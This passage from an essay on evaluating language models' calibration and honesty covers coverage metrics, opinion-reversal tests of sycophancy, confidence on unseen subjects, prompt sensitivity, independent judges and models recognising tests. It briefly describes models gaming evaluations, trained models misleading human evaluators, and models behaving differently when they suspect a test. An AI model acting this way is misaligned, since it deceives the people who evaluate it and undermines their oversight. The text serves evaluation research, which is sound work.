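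Reporting coverage alongside selective accuracy takes almost no extra work and would have exposed the legal model immediately. Coverage matters in careful studies too. Yona and colleagues left declined questions out of their scores, and the share of questions declined rose from 1 per cent with an ordinary prompt to 10 per cent when they asked for hedges. But coverage counts any answer, including a vague one. The k = 2 model could invent an answer to every hard question, state zero confidence and keep full coverage. A report should therefore also give the share of all questions that the model answered correctly. None of these figures shows why an answer is missing, so a tester has to read some of the responses to find out whether the model didn't know the answer or ran into a length limit.

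A researcher can test deference to the user's opinion by keeping the question the same and reversing what the user seems to believe, as Botas and colleagues did for the Pander Score. A model can't pass by always agreeing or always disagreeing with the user, because either way its answer changes with the user's opinion. But it can pass by ignoring users, so the test also needs prompts in which the user gives good evidence and the model should change its answer. A model can also pass by always replying that experts disagree, so some questions should have a clear answer, which would make that reply wrong.

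Testing confidence on unseen subjects shows whether a model has merely learned how well it does on the training topics. Yax and colleagues' arithmetic results show that a new category isn't enough if it closely resembles the old ones, so the test should come from a different dataset. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes such a test for Gemma 3 4B, which learned to state how consistent its answers were. On MMLU, which was not in the training data, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one rose modestly, from 53.5 to 61.6 per cent. Testing on new subjects can still miss firm misconceptions, because a model can hold them on subjects where its confidence is otherwise a good guide.

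Evaluators also need to vary how they ask for confidence. When Meyer and colleagues used equivalent prompts to ask for confidence in the same answers, the stated confidence changed by 4 to 8 percentage points on average, and crossed an 80 per cent threshold for 4 to 9 per cent of the answers. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) also reports that stated confidence depends on the prompt, though less in larger models. A developer who tries several prompts and reports the best result can therefore make a model look better calibrated without changing it.

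A judge not used in training can detect some of the habits a model learned because they scored well with the training judge. In the captioning study, the training judge also did the main evaluation, so the researchers compared it with GPT-5.2. The two judges' counts for each caption correlated at 0.54 for false claims but only 0.33 for missing facts. Three human experts agreed with 87 per cent of the original judge's individual labels. These checks make the broad findings more credible, but a judge that is poor at noticing omissions may well give higher scores to captions that say less. Different judges can also share a weakness. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had not supplied the feedback used in training, but the trained models still misled them, probably because the people who gave that feedback found the same kinds of argument convincing. A new judge therefore helps most when it also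 has something the first one lacked, such as the correct answer or more time.

None of these tests works if the model recognises them and behaves differently elsewhere. Pairs of questions about famous and obscure people look like a test, as do requests that state a penalty for errors. Some recent Claude models comment more often than earlier ones that they may be in a test, and a model may suspect this without mentioning it. Testers can make tests harder to recognise by taking questions from real conversations and placing them in ordinary tasks, such as asking for someone's birthday in one line of a long form. Real conversations rarely come with an answer key, however, so the most realistic tests are also the hardest to mark. Once a test is published, developers can also train on it. Sturgeon and colleagues warned against training on HumanAgencyBench, but a warning can't prevent it, and keeping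 questions private works only until they leak.
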